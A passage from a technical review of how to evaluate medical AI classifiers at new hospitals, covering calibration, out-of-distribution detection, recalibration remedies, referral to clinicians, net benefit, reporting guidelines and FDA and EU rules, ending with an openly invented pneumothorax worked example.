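| 0.70 to 0.85 | 86% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 8% |
| Above 0.95 | 1% |

A likely reason is that with more labels, the final layer makes more extreme predictions, which are better when the model can still rank the new cases and worse when it can't.

The change at an AUROC of about 0.85 is an association in these tests, not a general safety limit. Most combinations with a low AUROC came from tests that changed the task, such as using a polyp model to look for lymph node tumours, which no hospital would do. Among the tests between hospitals, only CLIP fell below 0.85, in eight of its 20 pairs. Still, if calibration on a hospital's own patients gets worse as developers add source data, the developers should check the model's AUROC on those patients before collecting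 more.

Temperature scaling fitted at the source worsened the ECE in 16% of the tests between hospitals and 61% of those that also changed the task. The results between hospitals would probably be worse in practice, because Koyun gave every hospital equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles, which removed differences in prevalence.

Koyun uses "OOD" performance to mean how well the classifier works on the new, shifted data, and did not test a detector for unfamiliar tiles. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* also uses "OOD" for external data. It produced sets of possible disease grades that were meant to contain the correct grade for 90% of patients, but with one network and method, they contained it for only 66% of the external images. This result shows a serious failure of the uncertainty estimate, but it doesn't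 measure OOD detection either.

### An ECG model in Ningbo

In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, to give separate probabilities for a normal ECG and four kinds of abnormality. They then tested the network, without changing it or its thresholds, on 15,931 ECGs from a hospital in Ningbo, China.

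The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.908 to 0.889, while the average ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.210. The changes differed greatly among the five categories. Each table cell gives the PTB-XL result first, then the Ningbo result.

| Category | Prevalence | AUROC | ECE | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45%, 40% | 0.940, 0.887 | 0.047, 0.085 | 77%, 83% |
| Infarction (heart attack) | 25%, 6% | 0.924, 0.918 | 0.080, 0.329 | 75%, 18% |
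| ST/T change (abnormal electrical recovery) | 24%, 43% | 0.932, 0.846 | 0.119, 0.138 | 70%, 71% |
| Conduction disturbance | 23%, 29% | 0.920, 0.906 | 0.159, 0.157 | 77%, 76% |
| Hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | 12%, 4% | 0.824, 0.885 | 0.216, 0.339 | 37%, 14% |

The average AUROC did not show how performance changed for each diagnostic class. For infarction, the AUROC hardly changed, but the ECE quadrupled and fewer than one in five positive results were correct. For hypertrophy, the AUROC improved while calibration got worse. For ST/T change, the AUROC fell the most, but the ECE changed only slightly.

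The training method explains part of the miscalibration. Tassaddiq and colleagues weighted errors on positive ECGs by the ratio of negative to positive ones to keep the network from underpredicting rare categories. This pushes a network to predict as if every category had a prevalence of 50%. The weights ran from 1.2 for normal ECGs to 7.1 for hypertrophy, and the higher a category's weight, the higher its ECE on PTB-XL.

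Infarction was much rarer still in Ningbo. If ECGs with and without infarction otherwise looked the same as before, a network that fitted this weighting perfectly would overstate the odds by a factor of about 17. It would predict a risk of about 47% for a patient whose true risk was 5%.

But something else must have changed, because a lower prevalence alone would not affect sensitivity or specificity. For infarction, sensitivity rose from 74% to 91% and specificity fell from 91% to 76%, so the network was giving higher probabilities to patients both with and without infarction. With the original sensitivity and specificity, the PPV in Ningbo would have been about 34% instead of 18%. The recordings, the patients or the definition of infarction may have differed. Tassaddiq and colleagues also had to translate the hospital's diagnostic codes into their five categories, which they acknowledge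 may have introduced errors in the labels.

The study also excluded 18,974 of the hospital's 34,905 ECGs because they had no diagnosis in the five categories or no usable recording. In daily use, the network would receive such ECGs and output five probabilities for each. The excluded ECGs would have been a good test for an OOD detector, but the study did not include a detector.

### Models that use patient records

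In *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification*, Li, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a model on records from one Boston hospital to estimate the risk that intensive care patients with heart failure would die in hospital. They then tested it on 9,837 patients from 208 other American hospitals. About 13% of patients died in each group, so a difference in death rates can't explain the results.

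The AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.804, while the ECE barely moved, from 0.033 to 0.036. Calibration did get worse by other measures. The calibration slope fell from 0.77 to 0.61, so when the model put one patient's odds of dying at ten times another's, they were only about four times as high. At the new hospitals, the model underestimated the risk for several groups at low to intermediate risk and overestimated it for the group at highest risk. Its average predicted risk was 11.3%, but 13.4% of patients died. In Boston, the predictions had been slightly too high, if anything, but the ECE did not reflect this change because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

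The study's figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The confidence interval for the Boston AUROC is narrower than the one for the new hospitals, even though it is based on only 223 deaths, compared with 1,319. The AUPRC of 0.296 at the new hospitals is also surprisingly low for a model with a PPV of 41% at a sensitivity of 66%.

*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports a similar pattern for a model that predicts long stays in intensive care after coronary bypass surgery. The model was trained on newer records from the same Boston database and tested on the same collection of American hospitals. The AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.645 and the calibration slope from 0.97 to 0.63. The model predicted about 5% too many long stays in both places, so a hospital that compared only the predicted and observed totals would have noticed no change.

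Lim, Gim and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*, found that both discrimination and calibration got worse. Their model, trained in Seoul, had an AUROC of 0.964 there and 0.870 to 0.890 in three databases from the United States and the Netherlands. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146 in Seoul and 0.199 to 0.254 in the other databases.

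Lim and colleagues say that the model underestimated the risk of death, but this doesn't fit the usual formula for ECE. Only 1% to 2% of the records came from the 24 hours before a death, so even a model that predicted no deaths would have an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.02. Either the model mostly overestimated the risk, or the researchers calculated ECE differently. Either way, a hospital would need the calibration plot to know how to correct the predictions.

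### Alarms that do not need diagnoses

A new hospital may wait weeks for reliable diagnoses, so some monitors compare batches of recent and older images and raise an alarm when they differ. Badea and colleagues tested what can be learned about a classifier from these alarms. They applied two public chest X-ray networks, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, to X-rays from a third source.

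Their monitors compared 200 new images with 200 reference images. Each monitor measured the difference between the two batches, then shuffled the 400 images into two random groups 999 times. It raised an alarm if less than 5% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large. One monitor used a summary of the networks' internal features, and another used five of the logits.

The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six artificial changes that left the outputs intact, while the output monitor raised none. Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Across both networks, the feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the output monitor for 52%. With unaltered images, each monitor gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests of each network.

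In a follow-up with two other networks, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 57 of 60 tests, so its alarms couldn't be used to tell which alterations were harmful. Half of the alterations raised the Brier score by no more than 0.0006 in one network and 0.0004 in the other. The monitor also kept only 64 summary numbers for each image, and it missed all six changes that the researchers had designed to leave those numbers unchanged.

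Badea and colleagues also tested whether the size of a change could predict how much performance would drop. They learned the relation from nine kinds of alteration in one network, then predicted the drop from the remaining kind in the other network. The table compares the errors of these predictions with the error from always predicting the average drop. A value below 1 means the signal helped.

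| Signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in the features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Of the nine signals, the average probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score and ECE would worsen, but they were worse than no signal at all for predicting how much AUROC would fall. The features best predicted the drops in AUROC and F1. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of decline it wants to detect before it chooses a signal.

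This advice is tentative. The researchers planned the Brier comparison in advance but added the comparisons for the other measures later. Every alteration was artificial, and both original networks fell short of the AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had required beforehand, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. The test also used the same patients throughout, so prevalence never changed. At a real hospital, the average probabilities would also shift with prevalence, and the relation between signal and harm could differ.

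These alarms also evaluate images in batches, so a hospital can use them to detect a change in its images, but not to identify which patient's X-ray the classifier should skip.

### Has any study measured all three?

Three general searches of arXiv and PubMed, covering 2025 and 2026, found no study that measured discrimination, calibration and OOD detection on the same external patients. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

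A few studies come close to measuring discrimination, calibration and out-of-distribution detection together on external data. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) report AUROC, ECE and the share of images referred to a radiologist for one external collection, but a referral rate doesn't show how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Badea and colleagues measured discrimination and calibration on external X-rays, but their alarms applied to whole batches rather than individual images.

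*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tried to identify individual wrong decisions. For findings that one network had flagged as present, the distance between the prediction and the decision threshold separated wrong decisions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 at three sites. Adding information from saliency maps, a kind of heat map, made almost no difference at two sites and worsened the result at the third. The fetal ultrasound experiments showed that finding errors is a different task from finding unfamiliar images.

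Researchers could do the missing study with existing methods. They would run a classifier and a detector, both fixed in advance, on patients from a new hospital and report the AUROC and calibration separately for the patients the detector flags and those it accepts. If the predictions were as poor for accepted patients as for flagged ones, the detector would not be protecting the accepted patients from poor predictions.

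## Repairing a model and referring cases to clinicians

If testing finds a fault in a model, the hospital can repair the model or have clinicians decide the cases it is likely to get wrong. Hospitals will often need to do both, because even a repaired model makes errors.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | Local data needed | Measure again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
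| New threshold | Balance between missed cases and false alarms | Wrong probabilities; poor ranking | Labelled patients, including enough sick ones | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV |
| Prevalence correction | Probabilities, if only prevalence has changed | Poor ranking; effects of new scanners or labels | The local prevalence | Calibration; results at the threshold; OOD scores and referral rules that use the probabilities |
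| Logistic recalibration | Average and spread of the probabilities | Poor ranking; a curved calibration plot | Labelled patients, preferably hundreds | The same, on new patients |
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough | Poor ranking; most errors in the average risk | None if fitted at the source | The same |
| Ensemble (averaging several networks) | Some errors of ranking and calibration | Faults that all the networks share | None | Everything |
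| Retraining | Ranking, if the new data are good enough | Faults in the new labels | Labelled patients, sometimes thousands | Everything, including the OOD limit |

A threshold can fail at a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a network with thresholds set on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) caught 42% of the lung oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH. At Stanford, it caught one case in 121, although its AUROC for oedema was still 0.83. A lower threshold would catch more cases.

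For a single decision, moving the threshold can have the same effect as correcting the probabilities. If every woman's logit from the ovarian model ADNEX needs to rise by 0.81, a surgeon can either correct the logits and act at 10%, or leave them unchanged and act at 4.7%. But without the correction, the risk on the screen is still too low, which matters if the surgeon tells the patient her risk or a colleague uses a different threshold.

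Correcting for prevalence needs the least local data. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics, lets an outside hospital enter its own resistance rate. The software then shifts every logit by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a rarer disease. The correction can do harm if something besides prevalence has also changed. In Innsbruck, it would have raised the coronary disease model's predicted risks, which were already too high.

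*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical imaging tasks, recommends estimating the local prevalence first, then recalibrating, then setting the decision rule. If the decision rule were set before recalibration, recalibrating would change which patients fall above the threshold.

Logistic recalibration fits an intercept and a slope to data from local patients, so it can correct more than a change in prevalence. A small sample is sometimes enough. In *MedJev* (2026), recalibrating predictions of death in hospital on 50 labelled examples cut the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03. But if 10% of patients die, the 95% confidence interval for an intercept fitted on 50 patients extends at least 0.9 in log-odds on either side, so the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 2.5. With 500 patients, the factor falls to about 1.3.

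Very small samples may not be enough to fit a correction at all. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, fits corrections on samples of 100 or 500 patients and records a failure if every patient in the sample has the same outcome. When 3% of patients have the disease, about one in 20 samples of 100 patients includes nobody who has it.

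The formula can also differ between groups. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a separate intercept and slope for each diagnosis. This can correct errors that cancel out across all patients, but each diagnosis needs enough patients to fit them.

*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) matches the remedy to the kind of error. Logistic recalibration suits errors in the average or spread of the predicted risks, and a more flexible curve suits a curved calibration plot. Neither helps if patients with the same predicted risk have different true risks. In the earlier example, premenopausal and postmenopausal women all got a 20% risk, and a formula that uses only that number must give both groups the same answer. The model then needs retraining or extra information. An updated model, like the recalibrated ADNEX, also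 needs testing on new patients.

The number of labels needed for retraining depends on the task. *MedJev* makes its predictions without local training. Locally trained models needed about 100 labels to match its AUROC for predicting hospital admission from emergency department records, and about 1,000 for predicting readmission within 30 days. For death in hospital, they did not match it with the labels available. Retraining an image network also changes its internal features, so a hospital has to refit any detector that uses them.

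### Calibration without local labels

A hospital without local labels must rely on a correction fitted on source data. Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) tested which corrections keep models best calibrated when the images change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: breast density on mammograms, disease on chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease, and tumour in lymph node tissue. They fitted each correction on source images and tested it on images from, for example, different scanners or tissue stains.

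For single networks, the most consistent method was temperature scaling with a few irrelevant images added to the calibration set. The researchers added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical networks, whose images look nothing like these photographs. When every method used the photographs, the more elaborate ones had no significant advantage over temperature scaling.

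In five of the eight tasks, including three of the medical ones, the gain came with worse calibration at the source. A likely reason is that the extra images make the network less confident about everything. Suppose a network has 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time at the source but 80% at a new hospital. Its ECE is 0 at the source and 0.10 at the new hospital. Lowering its confidence to 85% makes the ECE 0.05 at both.

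Lowering a model's confidence can do more harm than good when a disease is rare. Raising the temperature pulls every risk towards 50%. A T of 1.5 turns a 5% risk into 12%, so a patient who was below a 10% treatment threshold would now be treated. The ECE in this study measured confidence in the most likely answer, so a hospital should check the disease probabilities separately before adopting the method.

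Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction the researchers used. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks' probabilities differ. For example, probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50% average to 75%. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best under shift. Scaling the average instead usually gave better calibration at the source but worse on the shifted images. Adding the texture photographs often made ensembles worse.

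Networks adapted from foundation models were also better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both at the source site and under shift. Training methods that discourage extreme probabilities improved calibration too, but not consistently once the researchers also corrected the probabilities after training. None of the corrections used labels from the new site, so the study doesn't show how they compare with recalibration on local patients.

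"Platt scaling" refers to different formulas in different papers, so readers should check which one a paper used. Roschewitz and colleagues use the term as another name for temperature scaling, while *MedJev* and the intensive care study use it for a form of recalibration that can also shift the average risk.

### Answering some cases and referring the rest

A system that refers its doubtful cases to clinicians has two parts, the model and the referral rule, and an evaluation should test them together. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers. The error rate among answered cases is:

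error rate = wrong answers / cases answered

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the cases a model answers against coverage, the share of all cases it answers. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the cases from highest to lowest model confidence and recalculates the error rate as the model answers more of them. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate starts low and rises towards the model's overall error rate.

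Suppose a model makes 150 errors on 1,000 patients, and the clinicians have time for 200 cases.

| Cases referred | Errors among them | Errors left | Cases answered | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 1,000 | 15.0% |
| 200 least confident | 60 | 90 | 800 | 11.3% |
| 200 flagged as OOD | 30 | 120 | 800 | 15.0% |

Referring the 200 OOD cases does no better at catching errors than referring 200 patients at random, because 15% of the flagged answers are wrong, the same rate as for all patients. The detector may still be identifying OOD inputs perfectly, since all 200 images could come from a new scanner that the classifier handles as well as the old one, while the other 120 errors are on ordinary images of difficult patients. Detecting OOD inputs is therefore a different task from detecting errors. A hospital may still want to refer a knee X-ray or an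 unreadable image, but it shouldn't expect those referrals to catch the model's ordinary mistakes.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. A more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, avoided this problem by using an AUROC for errors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

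### How well do confidence scores find errors?

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images, without any deliberate shift. The simplest score, the probability of the predicted class, had an error AUROC above 0.75 on every collection. No other score consistently beat it, including ensembles and a distance-based score that had done well at OOD detection. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve error detection.

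Better calibration doesn't guarantee better error detection. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that gave the same answers and ranked them in the same order of confidence, but made one model overconfident. Their expected calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, yet both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

A more recent study of thyroid ultrasound had a similar result to the 2022 benchmark. Sadib and colleagues had chosen disagreement between five networks as their main referral score, but a score based on the highest class probability did better on the source images, with an AURC of 0.031 compared with 0.045.

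At new hospitals, keeping only the findings a model is more confident in reduces false alarms but leaves many. In the November 2026 chest X-ray study, between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported with the NIH thresholds were false alarms. Keeping the more confident half lowered that share by 6 to 14 percentage points at each site. For one network's findings at two hospitals in Hanoi, it fell from 57% to 42%.

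The same study shows that a signal can change between hospitals without identifying the wrong answers. For each finding, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat map was on the chest. In one network, the concentration fell at Stanford for five of the six findings they could compare. But keeping only the half of the network's NIH findings with the most concentrated heat maps raised the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%. The study tested heat maps rather than OOD detectors, so it supports the distinction between shift and error only indirectly.

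A referral rule can also fail when a model is used at a different hospital. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tested a model that detects diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. On images from its own source, the model referred 73 of 366 cases and missed no disease in the rest. On another collection, it referred about 20% of cases and missed disease in 519 of the rest. The paper attributes this partly to weak ranking, which recalibration would not fix.

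Repairing a model's probabilities can make referral worse. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) corrected retinal classifiers for prevalence and measured how far each one's AURC exceeded the lowest possible with the same number of errors. The correction improved this measure for every system on one collection but worsened it for six of eight on another. A hospital that changes a model's probabilities should therefore redraw the risk-coverage curve.

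### A thyroid model that referred most cases

Sadib and colleagues designed their system to help decide which thyroid lumps need a needle biopsy. It refers an image to a radiologist if its five networks disagree too much or if their average predicted probability of cancer is in a middle range. Otherwise it recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed. The researchers developed the system on 5,000 images and ran it unchanged on 614 images from another collection.

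| | Source | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were right (PPV) | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The last two rows use a disagreement limit set to let 80% of source images through. The researchers had originally chosen a limit for the external test that was set to let only 50% through. With that limit, 83.7% of the new images went to a radiologist, and 76.6% of the model's biopsy recommendations were right.

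Referring more cases is a reasonable response to unfamiliar images, but the system still made many errors on the cases it didn't refer. With the 80% limit, 83 of its 221 biopsy recommendations were for benign lumps, so its PPV was 62%. The lower prevalence of malignancy explains only part of this. At the source, the system recommended a biopsy for 80% of malignant lumps and 10% of benign ones, which would have given a PPV of about 83% in the new collection. The actual rates there were 58% and 22%, so the system had also become worse at distinguishing malignant from benign lumps.

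The system suggested skipping a biopsy for only six of the new images. All six lumps were benign, but with so few, the true share of cancers among such cases could be as high as 46%. The images sent for review included 98 malignant lumps. The study had no radiologists' readings of those images, so it can't show how many cancers the system and the radiologists would have found together.

### Net benefit

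Unlike accuracy or an error rate, net benefit weights false alarms by the odds of the decision threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients, TP the number of sick patients flagged and FP the number of healthy patients flagged. At a threshold t of 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary operations equals the benefit of treating one cancer.

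Van Calster and colleagues recommend comparing a model with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without, for a net benefit of 0.443. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428, and giving it to none would have a net benefit of 0. ADNEX's advantage over operating on everyone is equivalent to treating about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no increase in unnecessary operations.

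A decision curve repeats the comparison across all the thresholds clinicians might reasonably use. ADNEX beat both policies at thresholds from 5% to 40%, even before recalibration. But a model that is miscalibrated near the threshold can have a lower net benefit than a simple policy.

### Counting referrals and clinicians' errors

Clinicians also make mistakes, so their errors on referred cases belong in the calculation. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example are sick, and the threshold is 10%. The table includes every error, whether the model or a clinician made it.

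| Who decides | Sick patients missed | False alarms | All errors | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all 1,000 | 30 | 120 | 150 | 0.157 |
| Model 800, clinicians the 200 least confident | 20 | 100 | 120 | 0.169 |
| Clinicians, all 1,000 | 25 | 110 | 135 | 0.163 |

The clinicians make 30 errors on the 200 referred cases, where the model would have made 60. The combined error rate is 12%, slightly higher than the 11.3% on the risk-coverage curve, which covers only the 800 cases the model keeps. Referring those 800 cases too would add errors, because the model does better on them than the clinicians do.

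The clinicians' time also has a cost. A hospital can express the cost of one referral as a fraction r of the benefit of finding one sick patient, then subtract it:

net benefit after referral costs = net benefit − r × (cases referred / N)

Referring the 200 cases raises net benefit by 0.012, the equivalent of finding about 12 more sick patients. Referral is therefore worthwhile if the hospital would accept up to 16 extra readings for each additional sick patient found.

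In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues draw a joint risk-coverage curve that adds the clinicians' errors to the model's. The usual curve leaves out referred cases, so a model can appear to perform best when it refers almost every case. The researchers applied their method to ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened at any level of referral.

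The model and doctors together did better than either alone, but referring more than an optimal share of cases to doctors made the results worse. Doctors also made more errors on the cases where the model was less certain. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination raised F1 by about 4% over both the model and the doctors, while using 75% less of the doctors' time. These gains are probably optimistic, because Konuk and colleagues used the test results to choose the best confidence measure and level of coverage.

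The best share of cases to refer was higher at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines. A hospital can find its own best share by having its clinicians read a random sample of local cases, including ones the model would normally answer, and drawing the joint curve from the results. If clinicians will see the model's answer in practice, they should also see it in this test, because a wrong prediction can mislead even experts.

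## What to put in the report

A written evaluation should let another hospital judge whether the model would suit its own patients. The published guidelines help with part of this, but they differ on calibration, and the recommendations of Van Calster and colleagues, PROBAST+AI and the CLAIM checklist all omit out-of-distribution detection.

### What the guidelines include

In the final version of their recommendations, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. For ADNEX, the last plot shows that most women with benign tumours got very low probabilities, while those with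 malignant tumours got higher but more varied ones.

They treat sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as optional, because correcting a model's probabilities can make some of these measures worse, as it did for ADNEX. But a hospital that uses a fixed threshold still needs to know how many false alarms to expect.

For rare diseases, Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, recommend the AUPRC, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a model's yes-or-no predictions match the diagnoses. Van Calster and colleagues warn against all three. To satisfy both groups, an evaluator can add the AUPRC with the prevalence beside it, but should keep the AUROC.

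*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. Of its 34 questions, 18 are about evaluating a model. One is whether the researchers used appropriate measures of performance, such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Others cover sample size, leakage between training and test data, and whether the test set kept its natural proportion of sick patients, but none covers OOD detection.

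The main checklist for imaging studies, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), is less specific. Its 44 items include performance metrics, robustness, testing on external data and an analysis of misclassified cases, but not calibration or OOD detection, so a study could satisfy every item without a calibration plot. Tejani and colleagues also discourage the word "validation", which computer scientists often use for tuning a model, and prefer "external testing" for what medical statisticians call external validation.

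Two other guidelines are often mentioned. Van Calster and colleagues recommend TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist, for reporting the aims, methods and results of prediction studies. STARD-AI, from 2025, focuses on diagnostic accuracy, according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*. Radiology has many more guidelines. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* covers 16 publications, half of them general and half for particular fields or uses, such as prostate MRI.

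### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Some of its binding requirements, called "special controls", apply to a single type of device. *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (The Priority Review, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FDA issued final orders setting special controls for two types of analysis software. One type analyses images from a camera that the patient swallows, and the other predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that destroys it. The controls for the camera software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Manufacturers of other types of classifier have to look up the controls for their own device type.

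FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an agency statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for devices with AI functions and how they should manage those devices from design to maintenance. A later FDA agenda put the final version on its lower-priority B-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

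Separate guidance from August 2025 covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will assess them. Recalibrating a model at each new hospital seems well suited to such a plan. The FDA (2026) has also published a discussion paper requesting comments on how to evaluate and monitor generative AI devices, but it does not cover ordinary classifiers.

Researchers sometimes present their own interpretation of these documents as a legal duty. Koyun notes that the FDA's principles for good machine learning practice call for evaluation at clinically relevant operating points, and adds that in practice this means calibrated probabilities. But an operating point is a threshold, and researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity at a threshold even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

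Koyun also interprets Article 13 of the EU's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to report accuracy and known limitations under distribution shift. Article 13 covers the information that providers give to the organisations using their systems. Even on this interpretation, a provider could comply by describing how performance falls on images from a new scanner, without building a detector for those images. Manufacturers should read the regulation itself rather than rely on a research paper's summary of it.

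### What studies leave out

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviews that checked 421 imaging studies against the original 2020 version of CLAIM. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Each of these items was missing from at least half of the studies: measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, an analysis of misclassified cases, the planned sample size, and patients' characteristics in each part of the data.

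Compliance was higher after the checklist appeared than before, but has shown no clear trend since. The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and only three of the 28 reviews that used several readers measured how well the readers agreed.

A study can score well on a checklist and still have a serious gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviews models for detecting disease around dental implants on X-rays. The studies met between 67.5% and 82.5% of the items on the CLAIM checklist, but none tested a model on external data.

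Reporting of calibration and OOD detection is harder to measure. Van Calster and colleagues note that studies report discrimination more often than calibration, but the review of 421 studies has no figure for calibration or OOD tests because it covered only the items on its checklist.

### A minimum report

The table lists the information a hospital needs to judge a classifier that comes with an OOD detector. Evaluators should give a confidence interval for each result where they can. Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for net benefit, because statisticians disagree about whether intervals are useful there.

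| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number of patients and of sick patients at each site | Sets the precision of every other result and gives the prevalence |
| AUROC at each site | A pooled figure can hide a site where the model ranks patients badly |
| Sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold | A threshold can fail while the AUROC stays high |
| Calibration plot, intercept and slope | Show whether risks are too high or too low, and for whom |
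| Brier score, beside that of a constant prediction | Shows whether the predictions beat giving everyone the average risk |
| Predicted risks of sick and healthy patients, plotted separately | Shows how many healthy patients get alarming predictions |
| Net benefit, with a decision curve | Shows whether acting on the model beats treating everyone or no one |
| Detection AUROC and FPR95 for each type of OOD input, with the definition of FPR95 | Easy types can hide failures on difficult ones, and the two definitions can give very different numbers |
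| Share of patients flagged at each site | Determines the workload and can reveal a change in the images |
| AUROC and calibration for flagged and accepted patients separately | Shows whether the model works for the patients it will actually assess |

The Brier score is the least important row, included mainly for researchers who want to compare a second model on the same patients.

Evaluators should also publish their protocol beforehand, including the results that would count as a pass. Otherwise they can choose the most flattering measure afterwards, which Van Calster and colleagues call "performance hacking".

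### A worked example

The following classifier and all its results are invented. It predicts the risk of pneumothorax from an adult's chest X-ray and marks the X-ray as urgent if the risk is 10% or more. To keep the arithmetic simple, it predicts only risks of 2%, 20% or 80%. Its out-of-distribution detector is set to accept 95% of X-rays from the source hospital.

Before testing, the new hospital sets these requirements:

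- For accepted patients, the confidence interval for the AUROC must lie above 0.85, and the one for the calibration intercept must lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
- The detector may flag at most 20% of patients.
- It may accept at most 20% of any type of OOD image.

The hospital then runs the frozen system on 4,000 patients.

| Predicted risk | Accepted patients | Sick | Flagged patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
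| 2% | 2,600 | 50 (2%) | 240 | 8 (3%) |
| 20% | 560 | 118 (21%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| 80% | 240 | 186 (78%) | 180 | 19 (11%) |

These counts give the results below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Source | New hospital, all | New hospital, accepted | New hospital, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,400 | 600 |
| Sick patients | 220 | 390 | 354 | 36 |
| AUROC | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.91) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.90) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) |
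| Sensitivity | 86% (81 to 90) | 85% (81 to 88) | 86% (82 to 89) | 78% (62 to 88) |
| Specificity | 83% (81 to 84) | 77% (76 to 78) | 84% (82 to 85) | 41% (37 to 45) |
| Calibration intercept | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19) | −0.70 (−0.84 to −0.56) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.14) | −2.87 (−3.23 to −2.51) |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 (0.90 to 1.10) | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.76) | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.06) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40) |
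| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.207 |
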